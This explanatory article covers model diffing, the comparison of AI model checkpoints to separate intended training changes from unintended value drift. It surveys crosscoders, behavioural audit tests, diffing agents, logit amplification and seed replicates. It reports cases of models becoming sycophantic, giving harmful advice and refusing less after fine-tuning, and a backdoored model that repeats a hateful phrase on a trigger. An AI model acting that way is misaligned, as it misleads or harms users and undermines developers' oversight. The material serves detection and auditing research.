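# Separating intended training changes from unintended value drift when comparing model checkpoints

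## What a model diff is, and what it is supposed to reveal

A model diff describes how two versions of an AI model differ, usually the versions before and after a round of training. Companies update large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, several times a year, and an update usually changes more than its makers intended. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) open *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* by raising the possibility that comparing the two versions' internals could have caught the fault before release. Such a comparison would also have turned up many other differences, most of them harmless or wanted, and the hard part is picking out those that amount to an unintended change in the model's values.

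### How one model comes to have many versions

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which together turn text into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of one). Training adjusts the weights in small steps. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and so picks up grammar, facts and many styles of writing. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of example conversations to imitate the answers in them.

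Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Its simplest common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training". Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and varied datasets, then gave it substantial post-training to make it a useful assistant with the values the company has written down for it.

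A LoRA adapter is a small set of weights added to a model for fine-tuning. The developer trains only these and freezes the original weights, which takes less compute than training the whole model, and the adapter can be stored in a separate file. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some moment in training, though *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any successive version of a model, including one that differs only in its instructions.

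Some training stages may change a model's values more than others. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced a small Llama 3 model's stances on contested topics such as abortion through supervised fine-tuning and then through DPO and two other preference methods. The stances set by the end of supervised fine-tuning changed little during preference training, and the small changes came early. This result is based on two popular public preference datasets. A dataset whose preferred answers always leaned one way politically might well change a model's stances more.

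### An idea from software engineering

When programmers update a large program, a tool called a diff lists the lines that changed, so a colleague can review those instead of rereading the whole program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who reads perhaps 50 changed lines instead of a million.

The Clarity team at OpenAI, led by Chris Olah, proposed treating neural networks this way in 2018. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave an early public description of the idea in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. The purpose described there was to track a model's development during training in terms of high-level concepts, so that a human overseer could inspect it. Olah later joined Anthropic, whose interpretability team, which tries to understand what happens inside trained networks, made the term widely known. In *Sparse Crosscoders for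 Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) spelled out the comparison with code review, explaining that an auditor who trusts the version already in use could concentrate on what differs in the next one.

Comparing two versions of a model should be easier than auditing one from scratch, for two reasons. First, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effects of fine-tuning should be limited in scope because it uses far less computation than pretraining. Second, ordinary evaluations detect a problem such as sycophancy only if someone thought to test for it, while a comparison can in principle reveal changes that nobody had a test for.

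Unlike a software diff, a model diff comes without a record of why the changes were made, which is what matters most for value drift. A programmer writes each changed line of code and normally leaves a note explaining it. A training run can change nearly all the weights at once, and no one chooses any of those changes individually. When Anthropic's researchers compared Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found an internal component in Qwen that governed pro-government answers. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. They could not determine from the comparison whether Qwen's developers had trained the component in on purpose or whether it had come in with the data.

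### Three places to look for a difference

The most literal comparison subtracts one set of weights from the other. The result is exact and complete, but a human can interpret almost none of it. Even so, Dumas and colleagues list work that measured which parts of a network had changed most, and other work that multiplied the weight difference by a factor above one, which made a fine-tuned model's misbehaviour stronger.

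Activations are easier to interpret. They are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces for each token of text. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to represent one recognisable thing, such as a request for dangerous instructions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that finds such features. It has to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of features while using only a few at a time, which pushes each feature towards a single concept. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is active. To compare two checkpoints, they can run the same texts through both and use one dictionary to see which features became more or less active. They can also train the autoencoder directly on the difference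 between the two checkpoints' activations.

A crosscoder analyzes both models at once, using one shared list of features and learning two directions for each feature, one per model. If a feature helps to reconstruct the activations of only one model, its direction for the other should shrink to zero, and researchers can label it specific to the first. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its pretrained base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared. The team could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features. A few thousand of the shared features pointed in quite different directions in the two models, and the team suspected that fine-tuning had put existing concepts to new uses. Crosscoders can also make a feature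 look new when the older model already had it, so an apparently new feature is a lead for an auditor to investigate.

Some researchers use the term "model diffing" only for comparisons of models' internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the search for differences in features or in circuits, the chains of computation that connect features. Other researchers also use the term for comparisons of behaviour, which is what users encounter.

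*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two. It compares the scores that each model gives to every possible next token, before either model generates any text. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may score the token "cake" higher even in the middle of a text about something else, and the subject of the training can be identified from the tokens whose scores rise most often. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares whole answers. Both models respond at length to the same prompts. A language model then proposes a difference in plain words, such as "the new version hedges more", and another tests the proposal on answers to held-out prompts, without being told which model wrote each answer.

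Comparing the behaviour of two checkpoints requires no access to their weights, and the results are in ordinary language. The weakness of this method is that it can miss a change that appears only in a rare situation, because the auditor has to find a prompt that produces that situation.

### A model that learned to be brief

In a hypothetical case, a company finds its chat model long-winded and fine-tunes it on 20,000 conversations with short answers. The average answer drops from 310 words to 140, as planned. Someone on the safety team then gives each version 200 borderline requests about medicines, locks and household chemicals, where either answering or refusing could be defensible. The old version refuses 48 and the new one refuses 34, a change nobody had asked for.

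It helps to sort the changes by whether the company meant the training to cause them, and by whether they are changes in capability (what the model can do), style (how it puts things) or disposition (what it tends to do when it could do several things). With a few more invented findings, the company's list might look like this.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Finds the one step that matters in a long manual | Makes more arithmetic errors, because it no longer writes out its working |
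| Style | Writes answers half as long | Drops headings and greetings |
| Disposition | Stops adding advice that nobody requested | Refuses borderline requests less often |

Value drift is a change in a model's values, meaning its broad and stable dispositions, between two versions. The drop in refusals is therefore the only entry that might be unintended value drift. The arithmetic errors are a problem, possibly a serious one, but they do not show that the model now favours anything different.

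Real comparisons produce the same kind of mixture. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a model that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to give harmful advice with the original model. The comparison revealed the harmful advice, but it also showed that the original explained complex ideas in a more structured way. The paper also found that the use of tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two releases of Google's Gemini, a large change that appears to be purely stylistic.

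The table makes the sorting look more certain than it is. Suppose the safety team counted refusals with a program that searches for phrases such as "I'm not able to help with that". A model trained to be brief might now decline in three words that the program misses, in which case the measured drop in refusals reflects a change in style rather than disposition. Or the model may have become worse at recognising risky requests, which is a change in capability. It can also be unclear which column a change belongs in, because some people at the company may have hoped, without writing it down, that shorter training answers would also stop the model from refusing needlessly.

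### When is a difference a difference?

The team first has to consider whether the drop from 48 to 34 refusals could be chance. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and the 200 requests are only a sample of those the team could have written. If the team tested the old version again on a new sample of requests, it might count 43 refusals, or 52.

A null distribution is the spread of differences expected when there is no real effect. Suppose both versions refuse about one request in five, and each is tested on a separate random sample of 200 requests. Chance alone would produce a gap of 14 or more refusals (7 percentage points), in either direction, in roughly one comparison out of ten. If the team reported a drop in refusals when there was none, that would be a false positive. False positives are a serious worry in this kind of audit because the changes are often slight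 and, as Pope and colleagues stress, a false report is damaging. With 2,000 requests per version, chance would produce a gap of at least 7 percentage points less than once in a million comparisons.

The effect size, meaning the size of the change, is seven percentage points in both tests. Using more prompts makes the team more certain that there is a difference, but doesn't make the difference larger. With 20,000 requests per version, even a one-point change would stand out from the noise, and the company might reasonably not care about it. So somebody has to decide, preferably before testing, how small a change is too small to matter.

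Ciaperoni and colleagues include this decision in their definition of a behavioural shift, which is a change that exceeds a threshold suited to the measure and to the use of the model. In their example, three successive versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent care in 80%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With a threshold of 50 points, only the last change counts as a shift. The choice of threshold matters, because this one would also exclude a fall from 90% to 45%, which few hospitals would consider negligible.

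A null distribution also depends on which effect we assume is absent, and researchers hold four different views about what a difference should be measured against. One view is that sampling noise is enough, because the company is going to release this particular checkpoint. If its refusal rate differs by more than a new draw of prompts and answers would explain, its behaviour has changed, whatever the cause.

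Another view is that training runs should be repeated. The company could train the old model again with the same data, objective and settings, but with the examples in a different random order. If this seed replicate refuses 25% of the requests and the first run refused 17%, the short answers do not reliably lower refusals, and the drop the team has been studying was an accident of one run.

Those who favour control fine-tunes would have the company train another model on the same conversations, but with answers of ordinary length. If refusals fall just as far in that model, then almost any fine-tuning would cause the drop, and the brevity of the answers is not the cause. Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for such placebo controls to distinguish the effect of a particular intervention from generic training drift.

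The remaining view comes from causal tests of internal features. Researchers look for a refusal-related feature that is weaker in the new version, strengthen it while the model answers, and check whether the refusals return. If they do, this is evidence that the weakened feature is responsible for at least part of the change.

To combine these views, the company could train several replicates of the short-answer recipe and several of the control, send each model enough requests to keep sampling noise small, and then run causal tests on the features that differ consistently between the two groups. Each replicate requires another training run, though, so a team with a limited budget still has to decide which comparison to make first.

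## The view that behaviour beyond sampling noise is what counts

People who use a language model see only its answers, so a change in its weights or features has not yet helped or harmed anybody if two checkpoints respond alike to the requests people actually make. Any difference in their responses matters, whatever caused it. Researchers who take this view compare outputs and ask only whether the difference is larger than sampling noise.

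The view is also practical. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe two parties who might want such a comparison. One is a developer who keeps fine-tuning a deployed model and wants early warning of changes outside the intended area. The other is a regulator who certified a model and wants to know whether the company still serves the same one. Both can compare answers, since even the regulator, who cannot inspect the weights, can send prompts through the company's API, the interface through which outside programs use a model. Because theauditor is comparing two sets of samples, they can use statistical theory to limit in advance how often they will raise a false alarm.

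### A gambler who bets that the model has changed

The test that Richter and colleagues propose begins with a behaviour score, a number between 0 and 1 that a program gives to each answer. For toxicity they use Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. Scoring many answers from each model produces two distributions. The null hypothesis allows these to differ a little:

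distance(old scores, new scores) ≤ ε

The tolerance ε (epsilon) is the largest change that the auditor declares too small to matter. At ε = 0, any change counts. The test compares whole distributions because two models with the same average toxicity can differ in how often they write extremely toxic text.

A small neural network, φ, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The distance is the largest difference any such network can produce between its average output on the old scores and its average output on the new ones. For a yes-or-no score, this can come close to the difference in rates. The brevity-trained model refused 34 requests in 200 and its predecessor refused 48, so the distance between them would be just under 0.07.

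Now imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the models differ. Both models answer a prompt, the scorer marks both answers, and the gambler multiplies the money by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

The network has learned only from earlier prompts, so no bet uses the answers that settle it. If the network has found a real pattern, the money tends to grow. After each batch, the network trains again on everything collected so far, and the bets improve.

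If the null hypothesis is true instead, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that a gambler who starts with 1 and has no favourable bets has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor who announces a change only when the money reaches 20 therefore raises a false alarm in at most 5% of tests, however long each test runs.

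This lets the auditor stop after any batch, or add prompts to an inconclusive test. This is not valid with conventional tests, because someone who rechecks a 5% test after every batch and stops at the first significant result will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. Richter and colleagues did this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples, on pairs of samples from the same model. The repeated standard test gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs (8.3%) for two of the three models, while the betting test gave one in 24 runs (4.2%) for one model and none for the others. These counts are small, so the proof is much better evidence for the guarantee than this experiment.

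The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed changes, and the tolerance can make the test miss changes well above ε. In the refusal example, suppose the two models' refusals were unrelated from one prompt to the next. With no tolerance, a gambler who knew the best possible bet would gain about 0.75% per prompt and need roughly 400 prompts to reach 20. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the gambler must divide by 1.02 each time, which turns the gain into a loss, so the test would usually miss a seven-point drop. In practice, both models would refuse many of the same requests, which would make the test more sensitive, but the absence of an alarm still wouldn't prove that the change was smaller than ε.

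### What the test found, and how it depended on the tolerance

Richter and colleagues checked whether the test catches deliberate damage by fine-tuning three open chat models (versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral with seven or eight billion weights) on unsafe answers from a set of 50,000. They saved ten checkpoints of each model. With zero tolerance and at most 2,000 prompts per run, the test caught even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for those that had moved further. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

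Their next experiment comes closer to value drift. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on five bundles of ordinary tasks, such as translation, mathematics and turning data into text. None of the tasks was meant to affect toxicity, but average toxicity rose. The model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the most toxic, exceeding even the "uncensored" Llama included for reference. They set the tolerance at about 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings, which amounts to ignoring any change that an operator could cause by adjusting the model's randomness. All five models exceeded it in every one of 24 tests of 4,000 prompts. Detections declined as they raised the tolerance towards 0.076, the uncensored model's distance from Llama 3.

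For translation they chose the tolerance differently, allowing any change no larger than the one that worked examples in the prompt would cause. For the small Llama 3 this was about 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. Worked examples helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 much more, so the same rule produced a tolerance of 0.0604, over eight times as large. The test then found no difference between that model and the larger Aya in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was 55% higher. A rule that sounds reasonable can thus allow a large change because it bases the tolerance on an unrelated source of variation. The numbers are also hard to reuse in other audits. Estimates of the distance kept rising as the network received more data, so 0.0038 is meaningful only for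 a particular network and sample size.

Researchers have proposed other ways to decide which differences count. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) includes irrelevant rewordings of a query in the null hypothesis, so a difference counts only if it is larger than rephrasing would cause. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) converts answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, instead of scoring a behaviour. It reports both an effect size and a p-value. The auditor doesn't have to choose a behaviour in advance, but a change in subject matter can affect the result as easily as a change in values.

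### Searching for differences that nobody has named

A behaviour score covers only what somebody thought to score. In 2026 the Language Model Interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to get round this with "diffing agents". The agent is a language model that investigates two others. It sends a prompt, reads up to five answers from each model and decides what to try next, for at most ten turns. Then it either reports a difference, with the conditions under which it appears, or reports that it found none. The team ran the agent 50 times per pair of models, each time from a different starting prompt, such as a question about the capital of Australia. (They call these prompts seeds, which has nothing to do with repeating a training run.)

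Some of the findings concern behaviours that few evaluation suites would have tested for. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused a request about weapons or severe violence, it often added a suicide helpline number, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and repeatedly named them Elias Thorne.

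The team tested the agent on pairs of models for which they knew the right answer. When the two models were identical, it rarely reported a difference. In a harder test, they gave one of two copies a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition, such as answering in French when the prompt was shorter than 30 words. A separate language model inserted the instruction only when the condition held, because an instruction can change a model's answers even when it doesn't apply. A finding earned half a point for the behaviour and half for the condition, and a narrower version of either earned a quarter point instead. In one run the agent reported French answers to prompts under about 175 characters, which earned full marks. It generally identified behaviours better than conditions. In one run where the condition was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained,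 the agent reported that the models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently, and scored zero.

The team also tried subtler alterations, such as indenting Python code with two spaces instead of four. An agent that could compare the altered model with a second model almost always outscored one that saw only the altered model. An agent with only one model can't tell which of the model's oddities are new. In one run, such an agent reported that the model named all its dogs and cats Barnaby, but it had no way to tell whether that habit was new.

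Free search, however, loses this guarantee. The agent's instructions tell it to assume that the models are identical unless it can reject this at the 5% significance level, but nothing in the procedure enforces that threshold. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested other searches that use language models to find patterns in one model's behaviour. The false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are not real, was between 0.4 and 0.95. They reduced it to about their target of 0.1 by using half of the queries for the search and the other half for betting tests of the patterns it proposed. This lost 36% of the true discoveries on average, but a more flexible version found more true patterns under the same guarantee.

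Pope and colleagues also search for differences and test them separately, and they correct for the number of differences tested. They prompted one of two copies of a Gemini model to adopt a persona. They tried 36 personas, with four runs each, and the method recovered the persona in every run from prompts about other subjects. However, the number of confirmed differences is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. On 50 groups of prompts designed to bring out stereotypes, they confirmed about 37 differences after an edit to a model's stored knowledge, but only about 25 after another model had trained on a large collection of reasoning traces, a far broader intervention.

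### Which differences rise to the top of the list

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares two automatic methods that need only API access to the models being compared. Both use the two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt, a program groups similar differences, and a language model turns each group into a hypothesis. The second method passes all the answers through a separate Llama model with a sparse autoencoder attached, and picks out the features that are active more often on one model's text than on the other's. Because the autoencoder is attached to this separate model, its features describe the text and not the internals of the models that wrote it.

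A language model judge then tested every hypothesis on 500 new prompts to measure its frequency (the share of prompts to which it applied) and its accuracy (how often it pointed to the correct model when it applied). The two methods performed about equally on both measures. The first method's hypotheses were more general. For example, it reported that a model used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

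An important change in behaviour can appear far less often than a minor one. For the model that researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful advice, the hypothesis that it gave such advice was accurate whenever it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts. The hypothesis that it wrote shorter answers applied to 82.6%, as the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. An auditor working down a list sorted by frequency would have read about the shorter answers long before the harmful advice. Having language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was did not reliably correct this. On a scale of 1 to 5, three models gave the plain statement about dangerous advice an average of 2.67, compared with 3.33 for a statement about invented facts.

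### Making rare behaviour common enough to see

If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 answers, an auditor who reads a thousand will probably miss it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exaggerate whatever training changed. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token:

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

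"Before" and "after" are the logits of the two checkpoints, and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the amplification. A token that training made more likely becomes even more likely. The program draws a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, runs both checkpoints on the longer text and repeats.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice of which 5% was bad, then gave it an unrelated prompt from someone fed up with her husband. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Amplification can also give early warning. When OLMo 2, another small model, was 5% of the way through reinforcement learning, it refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but with amplification it complied 1 time in 25. After the full run, it complied 1 time in 100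 without amplification. In a third case, a model had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it repeat a hateful phrase. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50.

This method requires the logits of both checkpoints, which are available to a developer but often not to a regulator with ordinary API access. As Goodfire points out, the amplified rates don't estimate how often users would encounter the behaviour, so an auditor then has to test the unaltered model to measure how often each candidate behaviour occurs.

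Amplification also magnifies irrelevant differences, because α multiplies every change in the logits. Suppose training raised a token's odds by 10%. At α = 20, the strength used in the OLMo experiment, the odds become about seven times what they were before training, whether the token begins a threat or a bulleted list. Goodfire's published rates count only harmful or hateful answers, so they don't show how much else grew. An experiment in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* suggests that it could be a lot. The researchers located the points in an answer where two versions of Gemini disagreed most about the next token, and let both continue from there. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as whether a formula was enclosed in single or double dollar signs.

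Amplification therefore depends on a judge to sift the amplified answers if it is to be useful for rare harms, and that judge needs criteria for harm in advance. The judge can also flag too many answers as harmful. Goodfire's judge flagged one that advised the unhappy wife to try building a friendship with her husband before leaving him.

### The model that assumed its user was a woman

The main weakness of comparing outputs is that it can miss the trait that training was meant to instil, as a test on a model organism showed. Other researchers had trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 to assume that its user is a woman, for instance when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. When the Google DeepMind team's agent compared this version with the original, it did not report the implanted trait. It reported that the new model wrote shorter answers with less formatting, gave solutions to puzzles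 without any working, and, in conversations about safety, had stopped mentioning that it was an AI and that it could not give medical advice. These reports held up in spot checks.

The team blame the model organism, which they suspect fine-tuning had "slightly 'lobotomized'". Their explanation is reasonable up to a point, and a developer might well worry more about the missing disclaimer than about the trait. But real fine-tunes also have side effects, and an auditor cannot ask for one without them.

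Both methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* also missed the trait. To find out why, the researchers looked at their 1,000 prompts and found that only 57 gave the model much opportunity to reveal an assumption about gender. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models, and the judges found that fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judging was also inconsistent. In packing advice for Morocco, the words "especially for women" counted as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral in another. Yet the model did show the trait when asked about wedding clothes. Someone who believes that only outputs matter could reply that a trait which almost never appears in ordinary use is hardly important. This is reasonable for wedding clothes,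 but much less so for a model that behaves badly only when it handles someone's money.

The check on identical models could not have revealed the problem. Two copies of one model differ only by sampling noise, so the agent passes if it doesn't mistake that noise for a real difference. After a real fine-tune, some answers will almost certainly have changed, so with enough prompts a zero-tolerance test will reject the hypothesis that nothing changed. A report can then contain only true differences, with a false discovery rate of zero, and still omit the one the auditor needed.

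Defenders of the view can answer by using a narrow score and setting a tolerance. For example, an auditor can write a scorer that checks only whether an answer assumes a female user, apply it to prompts about clothes, gifts and travel, and state in advance how small a rise to ignore. Changes in length and headings then don't count, provided that they don't affect the scorer's judgments. This works well for traits that people already know to look for, such as sycophancy. It also complements open-ended search, since an agent can propose a difference and a narrow test on new prompts can confirm it. The Google DeepMind team expect that separating those two steps would substantially reduce their agent's false reports.

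A tolerance limits only the size of a change, so a test could flag a 13-point rise in the use of tables and miss a two-point rise in willingness to help with fraud. Auditors can distinguish the two only by choosing what to score, and they cannot write a score for a trait they haven't thought of. Richter and colleagues acknowledge several limits of this kind. Their test is not designed to find backdoors, and scoring deception from a prompt and an answer alone may be difficult or impossible. If a score is only loosely related to the behaviour of interest, the test may detect a change in something else. A test of several behaviours at once applies one tolerance to all of them, so an auditor who wants to allow a large change in style but only a tiny one in refusals has to run separate tests and correct for their number.

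All these comparisons also treat the checkpoint as fixed. This suits a regulator, who wants to know about the model the public is using. But a developer usually wants to know what the new training data did, and sending more prompts to one checkpoint can't show whether a second run of the same recipe would have turned out the same way.

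## The view that the null must come from repeated training runs

A claim that new data make a model refuse less is a claim about a training recipe, which is everything that defines a training run except its random choices. One recipe can produce many different models, so a developer first needs to know how much refusals vary among them.

Few developers publish this information. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, surveyed the model cards (the descriptions that accompany models) of 300 fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face. In a random sample of 200 models, 110 cards gave the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Only three of the 200 cards, and none of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, gave results from more than one run.

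### Where the variation in a score comes from

Suppose a developer trains R models by one recipe, tests them on P different prompts in total and collects N answers. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average score is roughly

σ²(run) / R + σ²(prompt) / P + σ²(response) / N

Here σ²(run) is the variance in the models' true scores, meaning the scores they would get with unlimited prompts and answers. The term σ²(prompt) is the variance in how strongly prompts tend to bring out the behaviour, and σ²(response) is the variance in a model's answers to the same prompt. A fuller formula would have another term, because two models with the same average can fail on different prompts. That term shrinks with more runs or more prompts.

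Repeating a prompt increases only N, so it reduces only the response term. Adding a new prompt increases both P and N, so it reduces the prompt term as well. These two terms make up sampling noise, and a developer can make them as small as desired by sampling enough prompts and responses. The run term shrinks only with more training runs. With a single run, it stays at its full size no matter how many prompts the developer uses, and its size can't be estimated from the data.

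Giving both models the same prompts removes most of the prompt term from the difference between them, because a hard prompt is hard for both. However, as *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, such paired tests control for evaluation noise but not for variation from training.

### Five replicates and one suspicious run

In a hypothetical example, a company trains five models with its current recipe and tests each on a separate set of 1,000 risky requests. The models give harmful answers to 12% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across the five models. The company then changes its training data and trains one new model, which gives harmful answers to 17% of another 1,000 requests.

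An auditor who considers only sampling noise would compare the new model with one old model that scored 12%, using a standard test for two proportions:

z = (0.17 − 0.12) / √(2 × 0.145 × 0.855 / 1,000) ≈ 3.2

The 0.145 is the rate of harmful answers in the two tests combined. Anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so these two checkpoints almost certainly differ. But to find out whether the old recipe could have produced a model like the new one, the auditor has to compare the new score with the spread of the five replicates:

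t = (17 − 12) / (2 × √(1 + 1/5)) ≈ 2.3

Under the root, the 1 accounts for the variation of the new run and the 1/5 for the uncertainty in an average of five. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the auditor needs a stricter threshold. For four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of replicates) it is 2.78, and the result falls below it. Equivalently, the 95% prediction interval for one more model from the old recipe runs from about 5.9% to 18.1%, which includes 17%. If the change of data had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in twelve.

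This does not show that the new data are harmless. Nine replicates of the old recipe with the same average and spread would have been enough to put 17% outside the interval. The company would learn more by repeating the new recipe. If five runs of the new recipe averaged 17% with the same spread, t would be about 4.0, above the threshold of 2.31, and the company would also know that the increase was reproducible.

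The example also shows that testing the same model on more requests helps little. At a rate of 12%, sampling noise on 1,000 requests has a standard deviation of about 1 point. The five scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and subtracting the sampling variance from theirs leaves a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.7. If the company tested one model on 4,000 requests instead of 1,000, the standard deviation of its score would fall only from 2.0 points to 1.8. If it split the 4,000 requests evenly among four separately trained models, the standard deviation of their average score would be 1.0.

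The t-test assumes that scores from one recipe follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which is sometimes badly wrong. Choi and colleagues trained 36 recipes 59 times each, mostly to detect invented facts in answers. Most runs of one recipe, based on the model RoBERTa-large, scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 scored below 0.70, and several were close to guessing. Almost no run scored near the average of 0.884. Rank-based tests don't need this assumption, but with one new run and five replicates they cannot reach the 5% level.

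When a training recipe occasionally fails, a developer may care more about how often it fails than about its average score. Choi and colleagues propose choosing a minimum acceptable score in advance and counting the runs that fall below it. If a recipe fails with probability ε, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − ε)^N. After five runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 37% at 90% confidence, and it takes 22 such runs to bring that upper bound below 10%. Choi and colleagues studied task performance, but the same arithmetic would apply to a limit on harmful answers.

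### What a new seed changes

A new seed can change several things at once. Researchers differ in which of these they let vary, and each choice defines a different null distribution.

| What varies between runs | What the null distribution covers |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software, with the seed fixed | Models that could result from running the same code again |
| The order of the training examples | Models trained on exactly these examples in some other order |
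| The starting values of a LoRA adapter | Models that begin the same fine-tuning from another random adapter |
| The sample of training examples | Models trained on other examples from the same source |
| The pretraining run | Models fine-tuned in the same way from a base model that was pretrained again |

If the company with the brevity-trained chat model wants to know what its 20,000 conversations did, it should keep them fixed across runs and vary their order and the adapter. To make a claim about conversations of that kind, it should draw a fresh 20,000 for each run. The second null is usually wider because it also includes variation in which conversations the company collects.

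Even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same model. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) notes that a widely used software library has a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors. Hardware can also affect scoring. In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, the same unmodified base model scored between 65.62 and 67.76 depending on the machine, and this range was larger than two of the effects under study (0.16 and 0.98 points). A developer who trains or scores all the old models on one cluster and all the new ones on another can therefore mistake a hardware effect for an effect of the new training recipe.

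### How far apart are models from the same recipe?

The most direct evidence on safety comes from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 paper from the National Research Council Canada by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of ordinary questions and answers, that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, for five passes through the data, and saved a checkpoint after every pass. A further experiment brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They sent each one the same 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled, which they call its harmfulness score.

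Every combination became substantially more harmful than the original model, whatever the seed, but the size of the increase was less certain. The widest gap between seeds was nine points, for Llama after four passes through Dolly, where one seed scored 0.73 and another 0.82. This overstates the usual gap, and part of it is sampling noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. On 440 fixed requests, that randomness could produce a standard deviation of at most about two points, so five scores would typically span four or five points, about half the gap. Some variation between seeds remained when the researchers turned off the random choice of words.

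Fraser and colleagues also repeated the test five times on the same model. Scores varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, enough that one lucky or unlucky test could change a researcher's interpretation. Both kinds of variation can affect secondary findings. On average, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful when they chose words at random than when they always chose the most likely one, but someone who had trained only one of these models might have concluded the opposite.

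Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) got a more dramatic result with a larger model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to explain differences of a few points between versions of their training data. Then they trained one configuration of a Qwen model with 36 billion weights under three seeds, changing nothing else. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. The sampling error for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, and they judged the variation from training to be roughly twice as large. The 7.7-point gap between seeds was larger than every single-run effect of data and recipe they had measured, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

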